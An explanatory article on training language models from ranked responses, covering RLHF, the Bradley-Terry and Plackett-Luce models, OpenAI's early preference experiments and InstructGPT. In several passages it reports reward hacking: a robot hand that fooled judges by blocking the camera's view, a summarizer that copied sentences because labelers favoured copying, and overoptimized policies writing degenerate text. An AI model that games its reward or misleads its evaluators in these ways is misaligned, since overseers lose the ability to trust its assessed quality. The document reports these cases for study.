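# Learning from ranked responses: RLHF, InstructGPT, RRHF, PRO and later methods

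## Ranked responses and how a model learns from them

Learning from ranked responses is a way of training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on judgements that one answer is better than another. A person or another program ranks several complete answers (responses) to the same request (the prompt). Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better ones. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT in 2022. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits the method with the success of that release.

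A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a judge supplies one comparison by ranking two responses, six by ranking four, and 36 by ranking nine. Training methods differ a lot in how much of a ranking they use, and it isn't obvious that using more of it gives a better model.

### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities at each step:

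π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Here the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

Products of many small numbers shrink quickly, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The sum still falls with every added token, which puts long responses at a disadvantage. To correct for this, some methods divide the sum by the number of tokens to get the mean log-probability. A mean of −1.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37, whether the response has ten tokens or a hundred.

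In this example, one model gives four responses to the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?" Response A explains clearly that the Moon's sunlit half turns toward and away from us over a month. B gives the same explanation in one curt sentence. C is correct but rambles. D fluently repeats the common mistake that the Earth's shadow causes the phases. A judge ranks them A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, where ≻ means "is better than". The reward scores in the table come from a reward model, a second network that gives each response a single number for quality. All the numbers are invented.

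| Response | Judge's place | Reward score | Mean log-probability | Policy's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1.2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −1.0 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | −1 | −1.1 | 2 |

Before any training on preferences, the policy's probabilities rank the responses B, D, A, C. Three of the six pairs are in the wrong order, and the false answer comes second. This is unsurprising, because a model trained to imitate text gives high probability to what people often write, and people often write that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases.

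### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. A model fresh from that training may continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy, in an example Lambert gives. SFT teaches it to answer. Trainers collect good responses and adjust the model to make each one more probable, by minimizing the loss

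L = −log π(y | x)

This is the same loss as in the initial training, except that it counts only the tokens of the response.

Only the good response y appears in that formula. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that minimizing this loss maximizes the likelihood of the observed data without accounting for other plausible responses. Suppose trainers fine-tune the example model on response A. The token probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising A's probability takes probability away from other responses, but the loss is equally low whether that probability comes from B or from D.

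Training only on good responses can even make bad ones more probable. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned OPT-350M on only the preferred responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, and tracked the log-probability of the rejected ones. The log-probabilities of both rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the preferred ones. The model was tiny by current standards, but the likely cause has little to do with size. Two responses to the same prompt share a topic, vocabulary and tone, so training that makes one more probable tends to make the other more probable too.

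A second difficulty is that, as Lambert notes, the preferred response is often just better than the alternatives shown, and all of the responses can be wrong. SFT on the preferred response would train the model to reproduce its faults. Training on a comparison assumes less, since the comparison records only that the other response was worse.

### Why people compare instead of grade

Trainers could get information about bad responses by asking people to grade each one, say from 1 to 7, but raters use such scales differently. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) lists inconsistent scores and poor calibration as weaknesses of grading, and adds that raters who see one response at a time can miss small differences. Comparing responses is also easier than writing them. Most people, for example, can tell a good explanation of the Moon's phases from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one.

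Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both grades and comparisons for the same responses from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. They converted the grades into comparisons (a 5 beats a 4) and checked them against the comparisons people had made directly. The two disagreed in 58% of 500 cases. That figure probably overstates the conflict, because "equal" counted as a verdict. If two responses both got a 6 and a judge then picked a winner, that counted as a disagreement. Such ties were likely common, since about 80% of the responses got more than a 4.

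The comparisons were noisy too. A fourth annotator agreed with the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit where one side had answered "equal". Training on comparisons also wasn't clearly better than training on grades. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on each and used both models to pick the best of several sampled responses. When people judged the results by comparing them, the comparison-trained model had a larger advantage over Alpaca than the grade-trained model, 11.2 points against 5.3. When people graded the results, it was slightly behind, 4 points against 5. The main reasons to use comparisons are therefore that they are easier to collect and don't require a shared scale.

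A comparison doesn't record how much better one response is than the other. Ranking A above B and C above D doesn't show which gap is wider. Some projects ask judges to rate the strength of their preference on a scale of up to eight points, but according to Lambert, they commonly reduce the rating to a winner and a loser before training. Meta included the size of the gap in the reward model's loss for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

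### The Bradley-Terry model

Since judges disagree this often, a model of their choices has to deal in probabilities. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to measure "playing strengths", and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each item i has a positive strength s(i), and its chance of beating item j is its share of their combined strength:

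P(i ≻ j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so it is convenient to write the strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score r, that is, s(i) = exp r(i). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp r(i) then gives

P(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))) = σ(r(i) − r(j))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. Only the difference between two reward scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities. A scores 2 and B scores 1, so A beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.73. A beats D with probability σ(3) = 0.95, and B beats C, which scores half a point lower, with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62.

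To build a reward model, researchers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number for the whole response. They then fit it so that the judges' actual choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

L = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

averaged over all the preference pairs. For the pair A and B the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped it would be 1.31. The strength of the correction is one minus the probability of the observed choice, which comes to 0.27 for A and B and 0.05 for A and D. Pairs that the reward model already separates well hardly affect it any more.

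The Bradley-Terry model places all responses on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Fang and colleagues note that four responses have six pairwise probabilities, which could in principle take any values, but Bradley-Terry fits all six with three free parameters. Having fewer parameters makes it possible to learn from sparse data, though it also means the model misrepresents judges whose preferences are cyclic.

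### From pairs to whole rankings

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes it with a judge called Alice, who chooses her favourite from all the items, then her favourite from those left, and so on. At each stage the chance of choosing a response is its share of the strength still on the table. For the four responses about the Moon, the strengths exp r are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, and the probability of the judge's ranking is:

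- A first, from all four: 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1.65 + 0.37) = 0.61
- B next, from the remaining three: 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.65 + 0.37) = 0.57
- C next, from the remaining two: 1.65 / (1.65 + 0.37) = 0.82
- D last, with no choice left: 1

The product is about 0.29. If all scores were equal, each of the 24 possible orders would have a probability of 0.04. Under the reward scores, the reverse order D, C, B, A has a probability of about 0.001, and the untrained policy's order B, D, A, C has a probability of about 0.007. Sorting the items by score always gives the most probable ranking (*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, 2017). Under the model, a judge would still produce some other order 71% of the time, so a single ranking that departs from the scores is only weak evidence against them.

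When K = 2, there is only one real choice, so the product reduces to a single fraction, exp r(i) / (exp r(i) + exp r(j)), which is the Bradley-Terry probability. The two models also agree on any pair within a longer ranking. If judges rank all four responses according to Plackett-Luce, they place A somewhere above C with probability σ(1.5) = 0.82, the same as if they had seen only those two.

This agreement follows from Luce's choice axiom, the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. In the standard objection, a commuter is indifferent between a car and a red bus. If an identical blue bus becomes available, the model lowers the car's probability from a half to a third, though nothing about the car has changed. Several near-copies among the ranked responses could distort the probabilities in the same way.

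### Pairwise and listwise losses

The negative logarithm of either probability can serve as a training loss. A pairwise loss is a sum over preference pairs, and each term depends only on the two responses in its pair. In a listwise loss, such as the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability, each response's contribution depends on the others in its ranking. "Pairwise" describes how the loss is calculated, not how many responses the judge saw, so a pairwise loss can use all six pairs from a ranking of four responses.

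The two losses respond differently if C's score rises from 0.5 to 2, level with A's. In the pairwise loss, the term for A and B stays at 0.31. In the listwise loss, A's probability of coming first drops from 0.61 to 0.41, so the upward push on A grows. The downward push on B from that first choice weakens from 0.22 to 0.15, because more of the probability now goes to C.

The two losses also give different values for the same ranking. For A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, multiplying the six Bradley-Terry probabilities gives 0.26, while Plackett-Luce gives 0.29. The pairwise product treats the six comparisons as independent, so it assigns some probability to combinations that no ranking could contain, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

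*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares fitting the full Plackett-Luce probability with splitting each ranking of K responses into K(K−1)/2 pairs, as OpenAI did for its InstructGPT models. Both methods converge on the true scores as data accumulates, but with enough data the full fit has lower variance, so it estimates the scores more accurately from the same rankings. This result favors listwise losses, but the proof assumes that judges follow Plackett-Luce exactly and that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, with only the last layer of the network left to train. Neither condition holds for real judges and fully trainable networks, so experiments are needed to measure the advantage in practice.

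A listwise loss does not have to use the entire order, either. It can use only the first factor, which is the probability that A is the best of the four (0.61), and ignore how the judge ranked the other three.

The scores in these losses can come from a reward model or from the policy itself. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods from 2023, RRHF and PRO, that both use the policy's mean log-probability as the score. RRHF applies a pairwise loss to it, and PRO applies a listwise loss. For methods like these, the fourth column of the Moon table is the starting point, and training has to change the order of the responses from B, D, A, C to A, B, C, D.

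### The three stages of RLHF

Classic RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to answer prompts. People then compare responses from the fine-tuned model, and researchers train a reward model on these comparisons. In the last stage, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores. The human rankings influence this stage only through the reward model, which conveys how responses compare by giving each one a single score.

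The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the judges, and a policy that maximizes its score without restraint drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. To prevent this, trainers keep a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference model and subtract a penalty from the reward. The policy then maximizes the average of

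r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

over its own responses. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. If training has made some response ten times as probable as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.23 of its reward. Most RLHF systems still used such a KL penalty in 2026.

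Early RLHF used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this stage. PPO uses another network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward. It raises the probability of a response's tokens when the response does better than expected and lowers it when the response does worse, which gives the policy the negative feedback that SFT lacks. Liu and colleagues explain that PPO also clips its updates so that no single step takes the policy far from the version that generated the responses. Training therefore involves four large models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Developers now include these stages in longer sequences, often with further reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Running PPO with all four models is expensive and unstable, so researchers looked for simpler ways to learn from the same judgements.

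## OpenAI's first experiments with human comparisons, 2017 to 2020

OpenAI developed the three stages of RLHF over three projects, the first of which did not involve language. People compared two options at a time in the first project, four in the second, and two again in the third.

### Pairs of video clips

Some goals, such as a backflip by a simulated robot, are easy to recognize but hard to write down as a formula. To train programs on such goals, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of a program's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call a tie, which counted as half a win for each clip, or decline to judge, in which case the researchers discarded the pair.

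They fitted a reward model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model scored every time step of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum:

P(clip 1 ≻ clip 2) = σ(Σ r(steps of clip 1) − Σ r(steps of clip 2))

They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes a predicted probability p to 0.9p + 0.05. This limits the effect of careless clicks. If someone picks the lower-scoring clip when the scores are ten points apart, the plain loss is 10, but the adjusted loss is 3. While people were still comparing clips, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the program to increase the predicted reward, and the improving program produced new clips to compare.

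The method needed few labels. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons gave results close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a researcher less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a reward function the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

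On seven Atari games, which were harder, people made 5,500 comparisons per game. The programs improved on most games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Q*bert the program never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro the program beat ordinary reinforcement learning, because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking another car, while the game gives points only for the overtaking itself. Each result with human judges came from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

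Christiano and colleagues reported that people gave feedback on about 0.1% of the program's interactions with its environment and the reward model scored the rest, which made human judgement affordable. For an Atari game, five hours of comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent in comparing clips than in scoring them. They also ran a test without human inconsistency, in which a program that knew the true reward supplied either exact totals for the clips or comparisons between them. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, so human consistency was not their only advantage. This was probably because the totals varied so widely in scale that a network had trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each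 reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better.

When clips were very short, judges spent most of their time working out what was going on, but for longer clips, judging time grew in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range. Judges of text also need some time at the start, since they have to read the prompt before they can compare responses.

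Two failures from this project came up again with language models. In the first, the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. A Pong program trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. In the second, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, and the judges thought it was holding the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding lines to the picture that helped judges estimate depth.

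### The best of four continuations

Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Labelers working through the company Scale AI read a prompt and four responses and picked the best one. According to the paper, they were shown four to spread the effort of reading and understanding the prompt over more responses.

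The loss was the negative logarithm of a softmax, the chosen response's share of the total strength:

L = −log [exp r(x, y_b) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) + exp r(x, y₃) + exp r(x, y₄))]

Here y_b is the response the labeler picked. The fraction is the first factor of the Plackett-Luce probability, and researchers later interpreted this loss as one model of choice among several. If the labeler picks A from the four Moon responses, the loss is −log 0.61 = 0.50. Training pushes A's score up with a strength of 0.39 and pushes B, C and D down with strengths of 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, so most of the downward push falls on B, the response with the next-highest score. The loss is listwise, but it uses only the labeler's top choice and ignores the order of the rest.

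Picking A settles three of the six pairs and leaves the order of B, C and D open. A choice among four carries at most two bits of information, compared with one bit for a pair and about 4.6 for a full ranking of four. Choosing the best of four therefore yields no more information per response read than comparing two. The only saving is that the labeler reads one prompt for every four responses instead of one for every two, which matters more when the prompt is a long news article than when it is a few lines of fiction. A full ranking would yield more than twice as much information from the same reading, although it takes more thought. A reward model can still learn how responses like B and D compare from other prompts where such responses are the main candidates for best.

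An earlier version of the project had asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a comparison, but Ziegler and colleagues had trouble telling good labelers from bad ones. When most ratings were 7 or 8, for example, a lazy labeler could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training as labelers got used to better responses. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as ratings.

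With the reward model in place, the researchers trained the policy with PPO and a KL penalty. Without the penalty, a policy rewarded for cheerful text wrote strings such as "instantly easily easily easily!" They also gave a formula for the best policy that any algorithm could reach under the penalty:

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The ideal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. In a test against this formula on an artificial sentiment task, PPO fell well short of the optimum after two million training responses but nearly reached it with more training. DPO later started from the same formula.

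Two of the four tasks were about style. The policy continued a passage from a novel, and labelers picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive continuation. With 5,000 choices, labelers preferred the trained model to the original GPT-2 on 88% of passages for happiness and 86% for description. Quadrupling the data to 20,000 choices made almost no difference. In 77% of cases, labelers also preferred the model trained on their choices to one trained instead to score highly on an existing classifier of positive and negative product reviews.

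A coding error during this work showed how effective the training was. The error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the policy toward the lowest scores while its writing stayed fluent. The researchers had told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the policy soon produced only such text, whatever the prompt. They were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

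### A summarizer that learned to copy

The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, for which the main models each used 60,000 choices. The table gives Ziegler and colleagues' figures for the share of texts on which a majority of three labelers preferred the trained model's summary.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
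| GPT-2 after SFT on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human writers on 96% of posts but lost to the posts' own opening sentences, so it had probably not learned to summarize. It had learned to copy instead, reproducing whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, whereas nearly all the sentences in the human-written summaries were new. It was selective about what it copied, starting with the opening words of 28% of Reddit posts but only 0.2% of those that began with "hi", "ok" or a similar preamble. This selectivity may owe little to the training, since the original GPT-2 also skipped preambles.

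Copying made summaries more accurate, because sentences copied from the source are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model for Reddit and 30 for news. The copying model had 26 accurate summaries for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for the SFT model, which paraphrased. Starting PPO from the SFT model reduced copying to 6% for Reddit and 30% for news, but only 11 and 20 of the resulting summaries were accurate, and labelers preferred the copying model.

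The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. That explains why labelers might prefer a copied summary to a false paraphrase, but not why they preferred it to the human-written summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labelers wanted to work fast and used the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." As with the robot hand, the model learned to produce what the judges would approve. The same pool of labelers did the final evaluation, so high win rates couldn't reveal the problem. The researchers noticed it by reading the summaries and measuring their overlap with the source.

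The labels were also noisy. Two labelers picked the same Reddit summary out of four 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the task, since labelers often had to choose among four summaries that each had a different fault. Collecting labels during training seemed to help with summarization, where labelers preferred the resulting model to one trained only on GPT-2's original responses about two-thirds of the time. But it also made label quality harder to control, because by the time Scale AI identified a poor labeler, the reward model could already have been trained on some of that person's answers. The researchers recommended collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trained.

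### Back to pairs for Reddit summaries

OpenAI's next project, which Nisan Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020, followed that advice. It again used Reddit posts, with larger models from the GPT-3 family, but labelers now compared two summaries at a time. The reward model used the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* attributes the faults of the 2019 models to labelers who often gave high ratings to mediocre summaries. This time OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing. Researchers trained them, answered their questions in a chat room, held video calls with them and tracked how often their judgments matched the researchers' own. OpenAI's post doesn't explain why it went from four options back to two, though choosing between two flawed summaries does require less weighing of one fault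 against another. But the labeler has to read the whole post being summarized to provide a single bit of information. InstructGPT later collected more information per prompt by having labelers rank four to nine responses.

Stiennon's team collected 64,832 comparisons, about as many labels as the largest models of 2019 had used, but each label compared two summaries instead of four. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures are much higher than those from 2019, partly because chance agreement is 50% with two options and 25% with four. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, researchers agreed with one another about equally in both projects, at 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. Agreement between labelers and researchers rose from below 0.3 to 0.54. This suggests that the improvement came mostly from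 the labelers rather than the simpler format.

A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons wrote better summaries than a 12-billion-parameter model that had only had SFT. Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries to the human-written ones on 70% of posts. That is lower than the 96% from 2019 but much more believable, because the earlier labelers favored copied sentences. Part of the 70% still came from labelers liking longer summaries, as the models had drifted to the longest length allowed. Controlling for length reduced the figure to 65%.

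The models also summarized news articles well, although neither the comparisons nor the PPO training had included any. With length controlled, labelers graded the 6.7-billion-parameter model's news summaries higher than the human-written ones. Its Reddit summaries received the top mark for overall quality only 45% of the time.

These experiments don't show whether two options are better than four. The labelers, the models and the starting point for training all changed between 2019 and 2020, and neither project trained reward models on both formats for comparison. OpenAI also didn't test spending the same money on having contractors write good summaries for SFT, so the advantage over SFT partly reflects the quality of the Reddit users' own summaries, which the SFT models had learned to imitate.

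### Optimizing too hard

OpenAI tested how far it could optimize a policy for a reward model's score before the summaries got worse. It trained several policies against the same reward model, with KL penalties from strong to weak, and labelers then judged the summaries from each.

Moderate optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse. The best ones had a predicted reward at about the 99th percentile of the human-written summaries.

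In one example, a 28-year-old man asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. A normally trained policy wrote that a "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics for the first time". An overoptimized one began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", mentioned damage to his fitness, and ended with a profane plea to change some "policy". Other overoptimized summaries ended with nearly the same plea, whatever the post was about. Labelers were unlikely to have chosen such text over a normal summary. But the SFT model almost never wrote anything like it, so the comparisons contained few examples from which the reward model could learn that it was bad.

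## InstructGPT: rankings turned into pairs for a reward model

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, continued text well but often failed to follow instructions. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced a list of further story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tried to fix this by extending the method from OpenAI's summarization work to any request a customer might make. The resulting InstructGPT models had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, rather than comparing two as in the summarization work.

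### Forty labelers and three sets of prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The researchers also graded the candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts. The labelers received detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

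Most of the prompts came from customers trying out early InstructGPT models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. People rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3, so labelers wrote the prompts for the very first InstructGPT model. OpenAI trained that model on the labelers' answers, put it in the Playground in early 2021 and collected the prompts customers typed.

| Stage | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | What labelers supplied |
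|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The SFT set was less varied than its size suggests, because OpenAI made several training examples from one instruction by changing the sample questions and answers that came with it. The responses were also short, and half of those to the labelers' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

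OpenAI trained the SFT models on this data for 16 passes. Their loss on held-out responses got worse after the first pass, but further passes still improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. Because the SFT loss was a poor guide to what people liked, OpenAI used the reward model's score to choose the final SFT models. The rankings therefore slightly influenced even the models used as the "demonstrations only" baseline.

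### Ranking four to nine responses

Labelers ranked responses that came mostly from SFT models, with some from models already trained with PPO. They first graded each response on its own from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. Then they sorted the responses from best to worst. The on-screen instructions encouraged ties between responses of similar quality.

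OpenAI used longer lists to collect comparisons faster. Four responses contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36, but the labeler doesn't have to consider every pair, because putting A above B and B above C also puts A above C. A ranking of four carries at most 4.6 bits of information, or about 1.1 bits per response read. A ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits, or about 2.1 per response, while comparing two responses gives at most half a bit per response. The 33,207 prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, including ties, compared with about 65,000 in the summarization project.

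Those pairs give less information than the same number of separate judgments. Response D is fluent but wrongly attributes the Moon's phases to the Earth's shadow. If a labeler overlooks that mistake and ranks D first, three of the six pairs are wrong. With nine responses, one such oversight makes eight of the 36 pairs wrong. 36 independent comparisons could carry 36 bits of information, about twice as much as a ranking of nine responses.

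OpenAI dropped tied pairs from the reward model's training data because the Bradley-Terry model has no probability for a tie. If a labeler tied B and C, the reward model would learn from the other five pairs but not from the judgment that B and C were about equally good. The loss also doesn't use the labelers' grades from 1 to 7.

### Keeping the pairs from one prompt together

At first, the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into a single dataset, as if they were independent. The reward model overfit within one pass through the data. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so the shuffled data could produce eight separate updates on the same text. This gives a large network many chances to memorize a response without learning what makes it good. Going through the data several times also caused overfitting.

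Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single element of a training batch. The network scores each of the K responses once. The loss for every pair comes from those K scores, and all the pairs contribute to the same update. With this change the reward model no longer overfit, and it predicted held-out comparisons much better. Training also required less computation, because nine responses need nine passes through the network, whereas 36 separate pairs would need 72, two for each pair.

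For one prompt, the loss is the average of the Bradley-Terry losses over all its pairs:

L = −[1 / (K(K−1)/2)] × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the better response in a pair, y_l is the worse one, and the sum runs over all pairs in the ranking. With the reward scores from the Moon example (2, 1, 0.5 and −1), the six terms are:

| Pair | Score difference | Probability of the judge's choice | Loss |
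|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A ≻ C | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| A ≻ D | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B ≻ C | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| B ≻ D | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| C ≻ D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The losses add up to 1.37, and their mean is 0.23. More than a third of the total comes from B and C, which the reward model separates least.

Each pair pushes its winner up and its loser down by one minus the probability in the table. Averaged over the six pairs, the net push is +0.08 on A, +0.04 on B and −0.06 on both C and D. OpenAI's 2019 loss, which used only the labeler's favorite, would have pushed B down the most and D hardly at all. The InstructGPT loss also uses the rest of the ranking, so it pushes B up for beating two of the three others and pushes D down about as much as C.

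The loss is still pairwise rather than listwise when the pairs are batched together, because each term depends on only two scores. Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight, whether it has four ranked responses or nine. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine make the estimate for that prompt more precise.

Ouyang and colleagues did not compare this loss with a Plackett-Luce loss on the same rankings, although splitting a ranking into pairs has a statistical disadvantage, at least in theory. Their experiment shows that how the pairs enter training matters a great deal. It does not show how many responses labelers should rank, because they did not test whether nine responses per prompt gave a better reward model than four, or than two responses each for a larger number of prompts.

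All three sizes of InstructGPT used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter version could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the researchers could add a constant to every score. They chose one that made the labelers' own written responses average zero.

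### The policy learns from scores alone

In the PPO stage, the policy receives a customer's prompt, writes one response and gets one score from the reward model. Training maximizes

E[r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

The first average is over the policy's own responses y to the prompts x. It contains the reward and the KL penalty, with the SFT model as the reference model and β = 0.02. The second average is over passages z from GPT-3's original training text. It rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text, with weight γ = 27.8.

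This objective contains no rankings, and it doesn't use the responses that labelers ranked. The policy instead writes about eight new responses for each prompt over the course of training. If it writes response A, it receives a reward of 2 but no information about B, C or D, or about which of them a labeler preferred.

Labelers only ranked the responses, but PPO also uses the distances between rewards, so a step from 1 to 2 counts as much as a step from −1 to 0. The reward model learns these distances from how consistently labelers choose one kind of response over another. If they prefer one kind 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss places the two kinds one point apart. A small improvement that everyone notices can therefore raise the reward more than a large one that people disagree about.

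The last term in the objective is there because PPO without it made the models worse at several standard tests of language ability, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, the largest model's score fell from 64.3 to 43.7 when the prompt included no worked examples. Adding the pretraining term raised it to 59.9. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the score fell from 78.1% to 74.3% without the term and rose to 80.7% with it. A stronger KL penalty, tried on the smallest model, didn't undo the damage even at a hundred times its normal strength, and it lowered the reward considerably.

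### How much people preferred the result

Labelers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3% of the time. GPT-3 did better when the prompt began with examples of a helpful assistant following instructions, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time.

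The comparison with the SFT model is better evidence of the rankings' effect, because both models learned from human-written responses. InstructGPT won this comparison 73.4 ± 2% of the time. Some of that advantage may come from other differences, since the reward model and PPO used many more prompts than SFT did, and PPO took about twelve times as much compute. OpenAI also did not test whether labelers could have produced a similar gain by using their ranking time to write more or longer responses.

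SFT and PPO for the largest model together took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that this small amount of training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarizing an article, InstructGPT made something up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Its writing was less toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for respectful text, but more toxic when it asked for offensive text. The two models showed similar levels of social bias.

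The training prompts came from people already using InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. OpenAI therefore repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little.

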